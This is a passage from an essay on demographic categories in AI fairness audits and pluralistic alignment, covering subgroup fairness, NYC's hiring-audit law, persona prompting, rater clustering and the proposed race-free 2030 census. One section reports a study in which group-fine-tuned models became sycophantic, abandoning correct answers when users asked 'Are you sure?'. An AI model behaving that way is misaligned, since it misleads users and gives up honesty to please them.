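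Pooling is also unsuitable when the record is complete. In the hiring table, the employer's files cover all 50 Black women, and it hired none of them. The same method with the same 5-point variation would give them an estimated hiring rate of about 19%.

### Checking many overlapping groups

Instead of estimating each cell, researchers can test a model against a long list of groups and correct it where it fails. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a test of whether a language model can stand in for human raters. On DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations with safety ratings, four models passed when the researchers drew human raters from the whole pool. When they required a pass in each of 13 groups by age, education, gender and race, three of the four failed with Latinx raters. The groups overlap, since every rater has an age and a race, but none combines two attributes, so an employer with the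 figures in the hiring table could pass a test like that.

Two computer science papers from 2018 extended such checks to combinations. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu defined subgroup fairness. They start from a set of attributes and a kind of rule for combining them, such as "Black and female and under 30". A decision system passes if, for every group *g* that such a rule can describe,

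$$\text{share of people in } g \times \text{gap between } g \text{ and everyone} \le \gamma$$

where *γ* is a tolerance that somebody sets. One algorithm searches for the group with the largest violation, another adjusts the system to reduce it, and the two take turns. With five yes-or-no attributes there are already 242 groups, because a rule can require "yes", require "no" or ignore each attribute. In the worst case the search is computationally hard, though Kearns and colleagues found that practical shortcuts worked on real data.

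Multiplying by the group's size keeps a chance result among six people from counting as a violation, but it also gives small groups less protection. In the hiring table, Black women are 5% of the applicants, and the employer hired none of them. Their gap is 30 points, so the violation is 1.5 points. The employer fails if *γ* is 1 point and passes if *γ* is 2 points.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum's *Multicalibration* concerns predictions instead of decisions. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group on a large list. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 raters a 60% chance of finding an image harmful, and 600 of them do. The model is calibrated overall. But if 100 of the raters are Black women, and 80 of them find the image harmful, the predictions are 20 points too low for Black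 women and about 2 points too high for everyone else. The algorithm looks for a group and a prediction level where the predictions are off, shifts them toward the true rate, and repeats. Each shift reduces the total error by at least some minimum amount, so the process must end.

Neither method requires anyone to decide in advance which combination matters, which improves on a list of 13 groups. Worst-group training protects only the groups that a developer has named individually. But someone still has to choose the attributes for either method. If a dataset has no column for religion, a rule can pick out Muslim women only roughly, through other attributes that correlate with being Muslim. The designer also sets the tolerance and the complexity of the rules, and these choices determine how small or unusual a group can be before the check misses it.

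### New York's fixed list of cells

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 includes a list of combinations of categories and covers software that scores or sorts people for jobs and promotions. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first law of its kind in the country. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results.

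The city's rules use the two sex categories and seven race and ethnicity categories from the EEO-1 form, on which large employers report their workforce to the federal government. The auditor has to report on each sex, each race category and all 14 combinations, dividing each group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group. For the employer in the hiring table, the ratio is 1.0 for both women and Black applicants. Among the combinations, Black men have the highest selection rate at 40%, so the ratio is 0.67 for white men and 0 for Black women. The audit shows the pattern that the court in DeGraffenreid declined to consider, but the law sets no minimum ratio and does not forbid tools with low ratios.

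The EEO-1 form has a manageable fourteen cells because it allows only one racial or ethnic category per person. The 2024 federal standard, which lets people choose several, would give 254 combinations of race and sex. The EEO-1 form counts Hispanic people only as Hispanic, and puts everyone else who reports several races into "Two or More Races". A Black Latina's results are therefore never included with those of Black women.

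An auditor may also omit the ratio for any category with less than 2% of the people in the data. The summary must still give the category's number of applicants and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio. With 1,000 applicants, the rule covers groups of fewer than 20, whose ratios would be very unreliable. But in most of the country, it would let auditors omit the ratio for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women at almost every employer. Because the threshold is a percentage, an auditor with 100,000 applicants could also leave out a group of 1,900, which is easily large enough for a reliable ratio.

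The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, relying mostly on complaints. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller's office found this enforcement ineffective. City officials had found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, describes a more aggressive approach across the responsible department, which has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff.

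Better enforcement of the law would not expand the list of groups that auditors must examine. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study in which hiring tools could pass bias audits and still discriminate by race in particular roles. A tool that rejects Black applicants for management jobs and favours them for warehouse jobs could look balanced if an auditor pools the results for both jobs. The law also does not require auditors to examine age or disability.

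## Whether a demographic label tells a model what people think

Knowing that someone is a Republican helps a pollster guess their answer to a question about gun laws, but a language model told to answer as a Republican may still not answer the way Republicans do. The model may misuse a label that carries real information, or rely heavily on one that predicts almost nothing. Researchers therefore can't reject the categories just because a model role-plays them poorly, or assume the role-play works just because the groups really differ.

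### Guessing a person's ratings

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how much different facts about a person improve a prediction. One language model read some of a person's past ratings and wrote a short text, a value profile, about the values behind them. It might note, for example, a high tolerance for offensive language. The researchers trained a second model to predict the person's other ratings from the profile. They repeated the exercise with the person's demographic answers, with the past ratings themselves, and with nothing. The information in a description *r* is the fall in prediction loss for people outside the training data:

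$$I(r) = L(\text{nothing}) - L(r)$$

They used six datasets:

| Dataset | What people judged | Raters | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA (one survey) | US opinion questions | 10,000 | 731,000 |
| Hate speech | Online comments | 864 | 37,000 |
| DICES | Safety of chatbot conversations | 160 | 65,000 |
| ValuePrism | Moral questions | 4,500 | 199,000 |
| PRISM | Chatbot responses | 1,400 | 8,000 |
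| Habermas | UK opinion questions | 259 | 3,100 |

The "raters" in ValuePrism are written values, rights and duties, so they have no demographics. The last two datasets are small, so their results are noisy. The comparison with demographics therefore depends mainly on the first three, and one of those has only 160 raters.

Past ratings gave the best predictions, followed by value profiles and then demographics. On the four larger datasets, the profiles kept over 70% of the information in the ratings, while demographics usually added too little to distinguish from zero. The exception was OpinionQA, where a person's full set of demographic answers beat the profile because political affiliation predicts so much in a political survey. Profile and demographics together generally did best, so the two don't contain quite the same information.

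The researchers then sorted people into clusters. An algorithm picked two, four or eight profiles from 100 candidates to minimize the loss when each person was matched to the best-fitting one. Two clusters kept 60% of the information in people's past ratings on DICES and 51% on OpinionQA. Clusters also predicted better than the best single demographic attribute with the same number of groups or fewer. Two clusters beat country on DICES, and four beat religiosity on hate speech and ideology on OpinionQA.

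The comparison was uneven, though, because the clusters used information about each person that the demographic groups lacked. To place a new person in a cluster, the algorithm needs at least two of that person's own ratings on the same task, while a demographic group needs none. The result is a good reason to use people's ratings when a developer has them, but it doesn't help with a new user who has rated nothing.

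On OpinionQA, an algorithm that never saw anyone's ideology produced one cluster made up almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another made up mostly of liberals. On DICES, the four clusters cut across every demographic grouping and differed mainly in how sensitive people were to toxic language. Ideology is an unusual demographic attribute, because people who call themselves conservative are already summarising their opinions. Labels like that predict political answers well, but age or ethnicity may predict much less about whether people think a chatbot's joke went too far.

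### Who calls a tweet sexist

*Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2026) groups people by behaviour without writing any profiles. Its data come from EXIST 2024, a research competition, and include six people's yes-or-no judgments on whether each tweet is sexist. The paper describes each of the 348 English-language raters by how often they said yes, how often they agreed with the majority, and how evenly their answers were split. A standard clustering algorithm then sorted the raters into three groups, whose members called an average of 22%, 44% and 64% of tweets sexist.

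Gender, age, ethnicity, education and country were not significantly associated with cluster membership. The strongest link was with ethnicity, at 0.13 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. This is fairly good evidence that no single label would have recovered these clusters, but weaker evidence that background doesn't matter. The researchers tested one attribute at a time, on the English data only, and about three quarters of the raters were White. Each set of six raters also had its own batch of about 57 tweets, so a person's yes rate depended partly on which tweets they got, which would make any link with demographics harder to detect.

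The same paper cites an earlier finding that demographic attributes explain roughly 8% of the variance in sexism judgments. That finding comes from *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025), which analysed the English and Spanish tweets together. Its abstract gives 8% as the share for demographics, but its results section attributes that share to "demographic variables and residual error", so demographics explain at most about 8%.

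Even that looks too generous. The statistical model estimated a variance of 33.72 between tweets, 5.54 between raters and 0.30 between languages. A model of this type also has a fixed residual variance of about 3.29. The share for the first three is

$$\frac{33.72 + 5.54 + 0.30}{33.72 + 5.54 + 0.30 + 3.29} \approx 92.3\%$$

which is exactly the figure the paper reports. The residual alone accounts for the rest, so the calculation has no term for demographics and can't show whether they explain a lot or a little.

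The large share for tweets mostly reflects that some tweets are plainly sexist and others plainly aren't. Pluralistic alignment is concerned with the remaining disagreement, where the same analysis found some sizeable differences between groups. The odds that a Latino rater called a tweet sexist were 0.46 times those for a White rater, and the odds for a rater in Africa were 0.06 times those for one in Europe. The odds for a Black rater were an estimated 5.5 times those for a White rater. Multiplying 5.5 by 0.06 gives odds for a Black rater in Africa of about 0.3 times those for a White rater in Europe, so someone who knew only that a rater was Black could wrongly expect higher odds.

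### When a prompt names the group

Even a demographic label that predicts something may not help a model. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open models (4 to 70 billion parameters) rate emails for politeness, tweets for intimacy and Reddit comments for offensiveness. They compared each model's ratings with those of real groups, first when the prompt didn't name the group and then when it did.

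They compared whole spreads of ratings, because averages can mislead. Four men and four women rated one comment about abortion laws on a five-point scale. The men all chose the second or third point. Two women chose the lowest point, one the middle and one the highest. Both groups have the same average. The similarity score for a model's spread *p* and a group's spread *q* is

$$s(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\text{EMD}(p,q)}{4}$$

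where EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the share of ratings that would have to move to make the spreads match, multiplied by how many points each would move. A perfect match scores 1. Asked to rate the comment as a woman, Llama 70B put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" and scored 0.67, because it missed the women who were offended. As a man it scored 0.91.

Without a label, the models fitted White and college-educated raters best. Models that had only the first phase of training scored 0.089 lower for Black raters than for White ones, and instruction-tuned models, which are also trained to follow requests, scored 0.047 lower. By contrast, *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three models on four tasks and found no clear bias toward any gender, race or education group. However, it measured agreement with raters' labels,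 while Occhipinti and colleagues compared spreads.

Naming the group helped models without instruction tuning match raters of every race and gender. For instruction-tuned models the average effect was close to zero, but scores rose for White raters and men and fell for Asian raters, women and especially Black raters. On offensiveness, the label "Black" lowered the fit with Black raters by 0.074, and "Black woman" lowered the fit with Black women by 0.087. Larger models matched people better overall but were no better at using the label.

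The averages suggest why. On a scale from 0 to 1, this table shows how far each group's ratings really were from the overall human average, and how far the label moved the instruction-tuned models:

| Group and task | Real difference | Shift caused by the label |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian raters, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

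The models exaggerated a real difference for Black raters, produced one for women that was almost absent from the human ratings, and shifted in the wrong direction for Asian raters. The exaggeration alone wouldn't explain the worse fit for Black raters, because a model that started at the human average and rose by 0.080 would end up 0.028 from the Black average, closer than it started. Occhipinti and colleagues found that upward shifts moved instruction-tuned models further from people's ratings on offensiveness but closer on politeness, which the models had underrated. Much of a label's apparent help or harm therefore comes from a general upward shift that reduces error on politeness and increases it on offensiveness.

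Adding more demographic labels to a prompt doesn't reliably improve a model's agreement with people. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that it can lower agreement.

### Outsiders' impressions and missing variety

A model's stereotyped answer could come from text that outsiders wrote about a group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, using 16 identities and 3,200 people in the United States. Some people answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of a different group would. The researchers then prompted four models from 2023 to answer with the same identities and checked which set of human answers the models' answers resembled more.

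They expected the model's answers to resemble the outsiders' because online text rarely states its author's identity. When a passage mentions a blind person, for example, the author is often someone else. When asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see "images of crowds at the border". A blind person might well discuss immigration without mentioning their sight.

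Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons for each identity on the question of what life is like for that group. The models were significantly closer to outsiders in 23 of the 24 for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, the pattern held for non-binary people but mostly disappeared for White people. It didn't appear on narrower tasks, such as explaining whether a message is toxic. The result is therefore strongest when a model describes a group's experience, and weakest for the kind of rating task that Occhipinti and colleagues studied.

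The second finding was flattening. On nearly every measure, all four models gave less varied answers within each group than people did. Across 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of five possible positions. When asked about non-binary life, the models often said it was hard to have their pronouns ignored, while the human answers included someone who uses both "he" and "they". When Wang and colleagues raised the randomness of GPT-4's output, it became incoherent before its answers were as varied in meaning as people's. Replacing the label "Black man" or "Black woman" with a name common in that group often brought answers closer to the group's own, though a gap remained.

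Newer models show related problems. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested Claude and Llama models against two large surveys. Among real Americans, political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles. In the models' simulated answers, political views explain 60% to 69%. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5% and up to 67%. The study describes this as the opposite of flattening, because the models made groups look more different from each other, not more alike.

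Flattening within groups can produce the same figures, however. The share of variation that a label explains is

$$\frac{\text{variance between groups}}{\text{variance between groups} + \text{variance within groups}}$$

Suppose the variance in opinion is 1 between groups and 9 within them, so the group label explains 10% of the total. If a model gets every group's average exactly right but reduces the variance within groups to 0.6, the label explains 1/1.6, or about 63%, even though the groups are no further apart. A high percentage alone therefore can't show whether a model exaggerates the distance between Democrats and Republicans or only leaves out those who disagree with their own party.

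Simulated people often vary less than real people. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study that found this on 154 of 164 outcomes. Giving the model more than a label can help. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, simulated people built from demographics alone were too uniform within each group. Adding real people's answers to other survey questions made the simulated answers more varied. This agrees with the value profiles study, where a person's own answers carried the most information.

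*Personas Are Not People* (2026) argues that the deeper cause of the flattening is treating identity as fixed, when the same person behaves differently from one situation to another. On that view, a longer description would still flatten people because it would still be fixed.

### Training on a group's own answers

A developer can also train a model on a group's survey answers. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao and colleagues did this for their 13 groups, using four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They compared three methods:

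- A line in the prompt named the group.
- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on replies that argue for the group's most common answer.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) used the same replies, each paired with one that argues for a different answer, and trained the model to favour the first over the second.

The test measured how often a model's preferred answer matched the group's most common answer on about 265 new questions. Across all models and groups, the average match rate was 40% before any change, 41% with the prompt, 45% with fine-tuning and 47% with DPO. The prompt wasn't a fair test of demographic labels, because it told the model that its *user* belonged to the group instead of asking the model to answer as a member.

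With DPO every group gained, but the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups widened on all five attributes. On education and income the differences in gain could be due to the choice of test questions. The other three are clearer:

| Group | Before | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40% | 53% |
| Republicans | 35% | 42% |
| Women | 39% | 48% |
| Men | 41% | 44% |
| Never married | 40% | 49% |
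| Previously married | 40% | 46% |
| Married or partnered | 40% | 45% |

In all four models, Democrats gained more than Republicans, and women gained more than men. On average, Democrats started ahead of Republicans, while women started slightly behind men and overtook them. Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may not recur.

Training taught the models something about the groups. On questions where two groups' top answers differ, a model trained for one group chose that group's answer 41% of the time, compared with 28% for a model trained for another group. This is better than a label alone achieved, but the model trained for Republicans still missed the most common Republican answer on more than half the questions.

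The study also measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, with test questions that mentioned no group. In one test, users described a personal conflict in which an online community had judged them in the wrong. Models trained for Republicans affirmed these users less than the original models did, while training for Democrats increased affirmation in three of the four models. In another test, a user replied to an answer with "Are you sure?" After DPO, models trained for Democrats changed a correct answer to a wrong one on about 10% of questions, and those trained for Republicans did so on about 13%.

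Some of this may be opinion rather than flattery. One user had left work for five hours to visit a grandmother in hospital, then quarrelled with a supervisor about a lunch break. The Democratic model's reply supported the user, while the Republican model's supported workplace rules. The closest question in the training data was whether people had reduced their working hours to balance work and family, and the two groups' most common answers were opposite. Either way, someone who chooses a model to match their politics also gets a different response about a dispute with their boss, and a score for matching survey answers wouldn't reveal that difference.

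Zhao and colleagues don't claim that the group labels themselves caused these differences, since the groups' answers also differed in other ways.

### Preference clusters as a replacement

If labels predict unevenly and models misuse them, a developer might drop them and cluster people by their answers instead. The case for these preference clusters is strongest for people who fit official categories badly. Mona, the invented Lebanese American widow, could be grouped with people who judge things as she does, whether she was listed as "White" or "Other" on the form. Nobody would have to wait for a census agency to add a category. The method of Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues also works when people have rated different items, and it describes each cluster in plain words. They argue that representing people by their values may be fairer than representing them by their country of birth, because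 people can choose their values on reflection.

Clustering still depends on human judgment, because the engineer decides which behaviour to measure and how many clusters to make. For the 390 Spanish-language raters in the sexism data, two clusters scored better than three (0.465 against 0.349) on the statistic usually used to choose the number. Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) sensibly chose three, because the two-cluster solution put people who called 7% of tweets sexist together with people who called 89% sexist, and because three matched the English design. But another team could have kept two, which would have grouped the same people differently. The choice of behaviour matters as much. How often someone calls tweets sexist doesn't show whether they object to crude jokes or to claims about women's abilities.

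A cluster's view can also rest on very few people. Each English tweet had six raters, but only 30% of the tweets had raters from all three clusters. For the two smaller clusters, the "majority" judgment on a tweet often came from one person.

Models can exaggerate the views of clusters too. Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) trained one model per cluster, then added preference training on only the tweets where clusters disagreed. After this, the model for the strictest English cluster labeled 95% of tweets sexist, although the cluster's members averaged 64%. The model for the most lenient cluster fell to 1.5%, compared with 22% for its members. Mixing in examples on which the clusters agreed largely fixed this. Training on what sets groups apart evidently risks exaggerating their differences, however the groups are defined.

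The political objection is harder to answer. Mexican American organisations could campaign for a census question because their members knew who they were and could say what the old category hid. People in the strictest cluster of sexism raters don't know that it exists, so nobody affected is likely to notice a mistake. They have no association or spokesperson, and no way to argue that the engineer drew the line in the wrong place. One advantage of their ignorance is that they can't start conforming to a classification they have never heard of.

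Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues suggest letting people see and edit their own value profiles. Mona could then correct a wrong guess about her values, and perhaps move to another cluster, but she couldn't challenge the number of clusters or what they measure. Wu and Bodhwani's open questions include whether users can contest such hidden groupings and whether the groupings stay stable across tasks and over time.

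### Finding out who is badly served

Another reason to keep demographic labels is that developers need them to see who is badly served. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users in two clusters of 500, and 90% of each cluster is satisfied. Each cluster includes 50 Black women, only half of whom are satisfied. About 94% of the other users are satisfied, so both clusters still reach 90%. Checking satisfaction by cluster would miss the problem because Black women are split evenly between the two.

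Two audits from 2026 relied on demographic labels to find whose views language models predict or match least well. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) found that every model it tested predicted political preferences more accurately for college-educated participants than for others. The researchers could see this only because participants had stated their education. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) examined cases in which a model gave a harmful-content rating that no human rater had given. It then used raters' demographic details to find whose judgment the model resembled least, and reported a consistent pattern of misalignment with particular groups across four small models.

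Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues accept this reply, although their own results favour profiles for prediction. A label that is a poor guide to a person's opinion can still be the right way to check for unequal treatment. However, an audit misses any group that its categories fold into a larger one, and needing labels for an audit does not justify putting them in a prompt.

Wu and Bodhwani propose a hybrid in which a developer keeps social labels for auditing and learns the remaining differences in opinion within each labelled group. This would preserve disagreement that a single answer for each group loses. But it still starts from the official list, so Mona's cluster would have to be inside "White", and small groups might have too few people to divide further. A developer could avoid both problems by forming clusters across the whole population and using labels only afterwards, to compare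 how well the model serves each group. People would still have to be willing to state their labels, and the developer would need a rule for handling any gap the audit finds that the clusters can't explain.

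## The case for using no group categories

Some governments and companies prefer not to ask people for group labels at all. Their reasons predate AI, and the largest current attempt to act on them is a plan to drop race and ethnicity from the 2030 US census.

### Why a government might stop asking

In 2003 Californians voted on Proposition 54, which would have stopped the state from classifying people by race in schools, public jobs and contracts. Its main backer, the businessman Ward Connerly, argued that the state could not get past race while it kept sorting people by it. The histories of Rwanda and India partly support his argument, since officials there hardened group boundaries that people had sometimes been able to cross.

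Governments can also use official records for purposes they didn't mention when collecting them. In 1942 the Census Bureau gave the US Army small-area counts of Japanese Americans, which helped the Army plan their removal from the West Coast. The historians William Seltzer and Margo Anderson later showed that in 1943 the Bureau also handed over names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington, DC. In 2002 and 2003 the Bureau compiled tables of Arab ancestry by city and ZIP code for customs officials. Those tables drew on an ancestry question that only a sample of households received, so removing race from the main form would not have prevented them.

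People could also object to being categorized even if no record ever leaked. An employer who asks applicants their race, whatever the reason, signals that it matters, and some applicants want to be judged without regard to it. A mother who mentions her surname while asking a chatbot about phones in schools, and is given the views of "Latino parents", might object for the same reason.

California voters rejected the measure by about 64% to 36%. Public health groups had campaigned against it because they expected to lose data on who falls ill.

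### What goes unseen without categories

The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) renews the health argument with the example of heart disease, which killed about 85,000 Black and 520,000 White Americans in 2023. The paper gives a death rate 21% higher for Black Americans, although the counts alone make heart disease look like mainly a White problem.

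Showing this requires adjusting for age as well as population size. With roughly 42 million Black and 195 million White Americans, the raw rates are about 202 and 267 deaths per 100,000, so the White rate still looks higher. Adjusting for age reverses the order, because White Americans are older on average. Health officials therefore need population counts by race and age together, and these counts can be small for a single county.

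Ignoring race doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. The US Internal Revenue Service does not ask taxpayers their race or use it to choose whom to audit. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023) estimated race from names and addresses and found that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. Much of the gap arose among people claiming a tax credit for low-paid workers.

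A defender of abstaining could point out that the remedy needed no racial category. In the study's simulations, choosing audits to find the most unpaid tax did not produce a higher audit rate for Black taxpayers. Critics had also complained for years that the agency audited poor claimants too much. But without some way to tell who was Black, nobody could measure the racial gap or check whether a reform had closed it.

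### The plan for a 2030 census without race

On September 10, 2026, the Census Bureau proposed a rule that would bar questions about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the 2030 census form and any other questionnaire the Bureau uses to count the population.

The Census Bureau argues in its notice *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) that the census has one constitutional purpose, which is to divide House seats among the states. It wants the count to be "colorblind" and undistorted by questions about "immaterial personal characteristics, such as race". The language recalls Justice John Marshall Harlan, who wrote in an 1896 dissent against segregation that the Constitution is colour-blind.

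Dividing House seats requires only a total for each state, so the race question is unnecessary for that purpose, but this doesn't show that it distorts the total. It would do so only if it put people off returning the form or led them to leave someone out. Contreras reports that, according to the Bureau, a shorter form could encourage more people to respond, and greater use of government records would reduce the need for some questions. The rest of the proposal weakens that reason. It would leave noncitizens without green cards out of the count for House seats, and it suggests a citizenship question, which the Bureau's own research indicates would probably make the count less accurate.

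The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) lists other reasons the Bureau has: the sensitivity of demographic answers, lawsuits over how it protected the 2020 data, and *Louisiana v. Callais*, an April 2026 Supreme Court decision that made it much harder to challenge voting maps as discriminatory.

The worry about privacy is serious. The Bureau's internal tests showed that someone who linked the 2010 records to commercial data could identify more than 52 million people. For 2020 the Bureau therefore used differential privacy, which adds calculated random error to published figures to prevent anyone from identifying individuals. But the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, has since banned adding such error. Detailed race tables are riskier to publish partly because the department has removed their best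 protection.

### What the other surveys can't replace

The proposal would keep race questions on the American Community Survey and other surveys. In Axios' *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (2026), Terri Ann Lowenthal, a former congressional census aide, objects that the American Community Survey's data are too coarse for enforcing laws on voting, housing and schools. The survey's sample size supports her objection. It completes about two million interviews a year, so over five years it reaches roughly 7% of the country's some 145 million homes. In a neighbourhood with 60 Native American residents, that is about four people.

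The survey also depends on the census, because the Bureau adjusts the survey's weights to match population estimates by age, sex and race, and those estimates start from the last full count. Without a new count by race, the estimates would have to start from the 2020 count or from other records. Pollsters would have the same problem. The Insights Association, which represents market researchers, told the commerce secretary that they need "an authoritative, universal benchmark". Pew weights its panel to federal figures, so errors could eventually affect the survey answers that developers use to train models.

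Civil rights organisations have a more immediate use for the data. MALDEF (2026), a Latino legal group, told the Census Bureau that it relies on census data to investigate complaints about voting access and bring cases. Comparing how different groups vote requires knowing how many members of each live in a district, often precinct by precinct.

### The response, and what Americans think

The Bureau extended the deadline for public comment from October 13 to November 2. By then it had received 149,928 comments, according to Hands Off Our Census. An outside analysis of 52,424 of them, cited by Contreras, found that 86% opposed the overall proposal and 88% discussed the removal of race and ethnicity.

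House members split along party lines, with 153 Democrats writing against the rule and 45 Republicans writing in support, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026). More than 200 advocacy groups joined one set of comments. Tribes, cities and the American Statistical Association also took part.

The 86% is not an estimate of public opinion, because comments come from people who care enough to write, often after a campaign asks them to. Ten months before the proposal, Mandapat and colleagues at Pew reported that Americans differ on whether the government should ask about race at all, so neither side can claim that the public clearly agrees with it. Someone may also dislike the question and still want the government to be able to detect discrimination.

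As of early December 2026, the Bureau had not published a final rule. New York's attorney general has said she is exploring legal options. Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) notes that the Constitution gives Congress final authority over the census and that a new administration could reverse the plan after taking office in 2029.

### What France uses instead

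France has gone without official racial categories for decades. Its data protection law generally forbids processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, with exceptions such as when the person consents. In 2007 parliament tried to loosen this rule for researchers through an immigration bill, but the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, struck down the provision on November 15.

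One ground was procedural, since the provision had too little to do with the bill. The other was Article 1 of the constitution, which guarantees equality before the law without distinction of origin, race or religion. The Council held that studies of diversity and discrimination could use objective data but not rest on ethnic origin or race. Its official commentary gave names, geographic origin and previous nationality as examples of objective data, and accepted questions about people's own sense of belonging. It mainly ruled out a standard list of ethnic or racial categories, of the kind Directive 15 provides in the United States.

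French researchers have found several ways around the missing list:

- **Family origins.** *Trajectories and Origins*, a large survey that two national institutes ran in 2008–09 and 2019–20, asks where people and their parents were born, what nationality they held, and whether they have experienced discrimination.
- **Names.** For *Identifying Barriers to Muslim Integration in France* (2010), Adida, Laitin and Valfort sent employers matching CVs from two invented women with the same Senegalese surname. Marie Diouf got a positive response from 21% of employers and Khadija Diouf from 8%.
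- **Appearance.** For *Profiling Minorities* (2009), Jobard and Lévy had observers at Paris stations note the apparent race of passers-by and of people the police stopped. Officers stopped people who looked Black or Arab several times as often as people who looked White.

These studies are good evidence that discrimination exists in France. The CV experiment is better than a census for showing what caused the difference, because the researchers changed only the parts of the CV that signalled religion. But it can't show how many Black people live in a district or whether their children finish school.

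Data on birthplace also miss some racial and ethnic differences. A Black Parisian whose grandparents came from Senegal, but whose parents were born in France, looks the same in these data as a neighbour whose family has always lived in France. In 2025 the French census, which does not ask about race, added an optional question about parents' birthplace. Some unions and human rights groups urged people not to answer it, fearing that a future government might misuse the data.

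### Estimating race from a name and an address

In the United States, organisations that don't ask about race often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The method combines the racial make-up of a surname with that of a neighbourhood. For race *r*, surname *s* and address area *a*, it calculates

$$P(r \mid s, a) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(a \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} P(r' \mid s)\,P(a \mid r')}$$

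Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White. One in 10,000 Black Americans lives in a particular area, compared with one in 50,000 White Americans. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by the fraction of that group living in the area gives 0.4 × 0.0001 = 0.00004 for Black people and 0.6 × 0.00002 = 0.000012 for White people. The probability that a resident with that surname is Black is 0.00004 divided by the sum of the two products, or about 77%.

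The calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated. It also needs tables of surnames and neighbourhoods by race, which in the United States come from the census. If the 2030 census does not ask about race, these estimates, the usual substitute for asking people their race, will become less accurate as the old tables age. The estimates can also use only the categories in those tables. An analyst using tables with no Middle Eastern category would probably classify Mona as White.

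Even correct probabilities can hide unfair treatment. Suppose a lender approves 50% of Black applicants and 80% of White applicants in each of two neighbourhoods:

| | Black applicants | White applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northside | 80 | 20 | 56 of 100 |
| Southside | 20 | 80 | 74 of 100 |

An analyst who knows only the neighbourhoods gives everyone in Northside an 80% chance of being Black, and everyone in Southside a 20% chance. Weighting the approvals by these probabilities gives

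$$\text{Black: } \frac{0.8 \times 56 + 0.2 \times 74}{100} = 59.6\% \qquad \text{White: } \frac{0.2 \times 56 + 0.8 \times 74}{100} = 70.4\%$$

The estimated gap is about 11 points, but the real one is 30. The estimate is too low because the analyst spread each neighbourhood's approvals evenly over its residents, and the lender did not.

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race Is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) introduces a correction that uses differences between surnames within the same area and assumes that a surname affects the outcome only through race and other recorded facts. On North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, the correction cut the error in estimated party differences by up to 84%. The assumption is less safe for hiring or lending, where a decision-maker may react to the name itself, as French employers apparently did to "Khadija".

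*Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Osoba and colleagues, 2024) describes a method LinkedIn built to compare how its AI systems perform for different racial and ethnic groups while keeping estimates about individual members private. The method combines race estimates based on surname and location with a small survey in which members state their own race. Cryptography lets two parties compute a joint result without showing each other their data, and differential privacy protects the output.

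In *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues improved estimates of racial disparity by adding other information about each person, and tested the method on home loan and voter data. This makes the audit more accurate, but the analyst collects more facts about people to guess their race, which nobody asked them to state.

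LinkedIn's design protects members against exposure but not misclassification. A member who never sees the estimate can't correct it, and someone who identifies with two categories, or none, has no way to say so. Whoever runs the calculation chooses the categories and tables. The member survey restores some self-identification, but only for those who answer.

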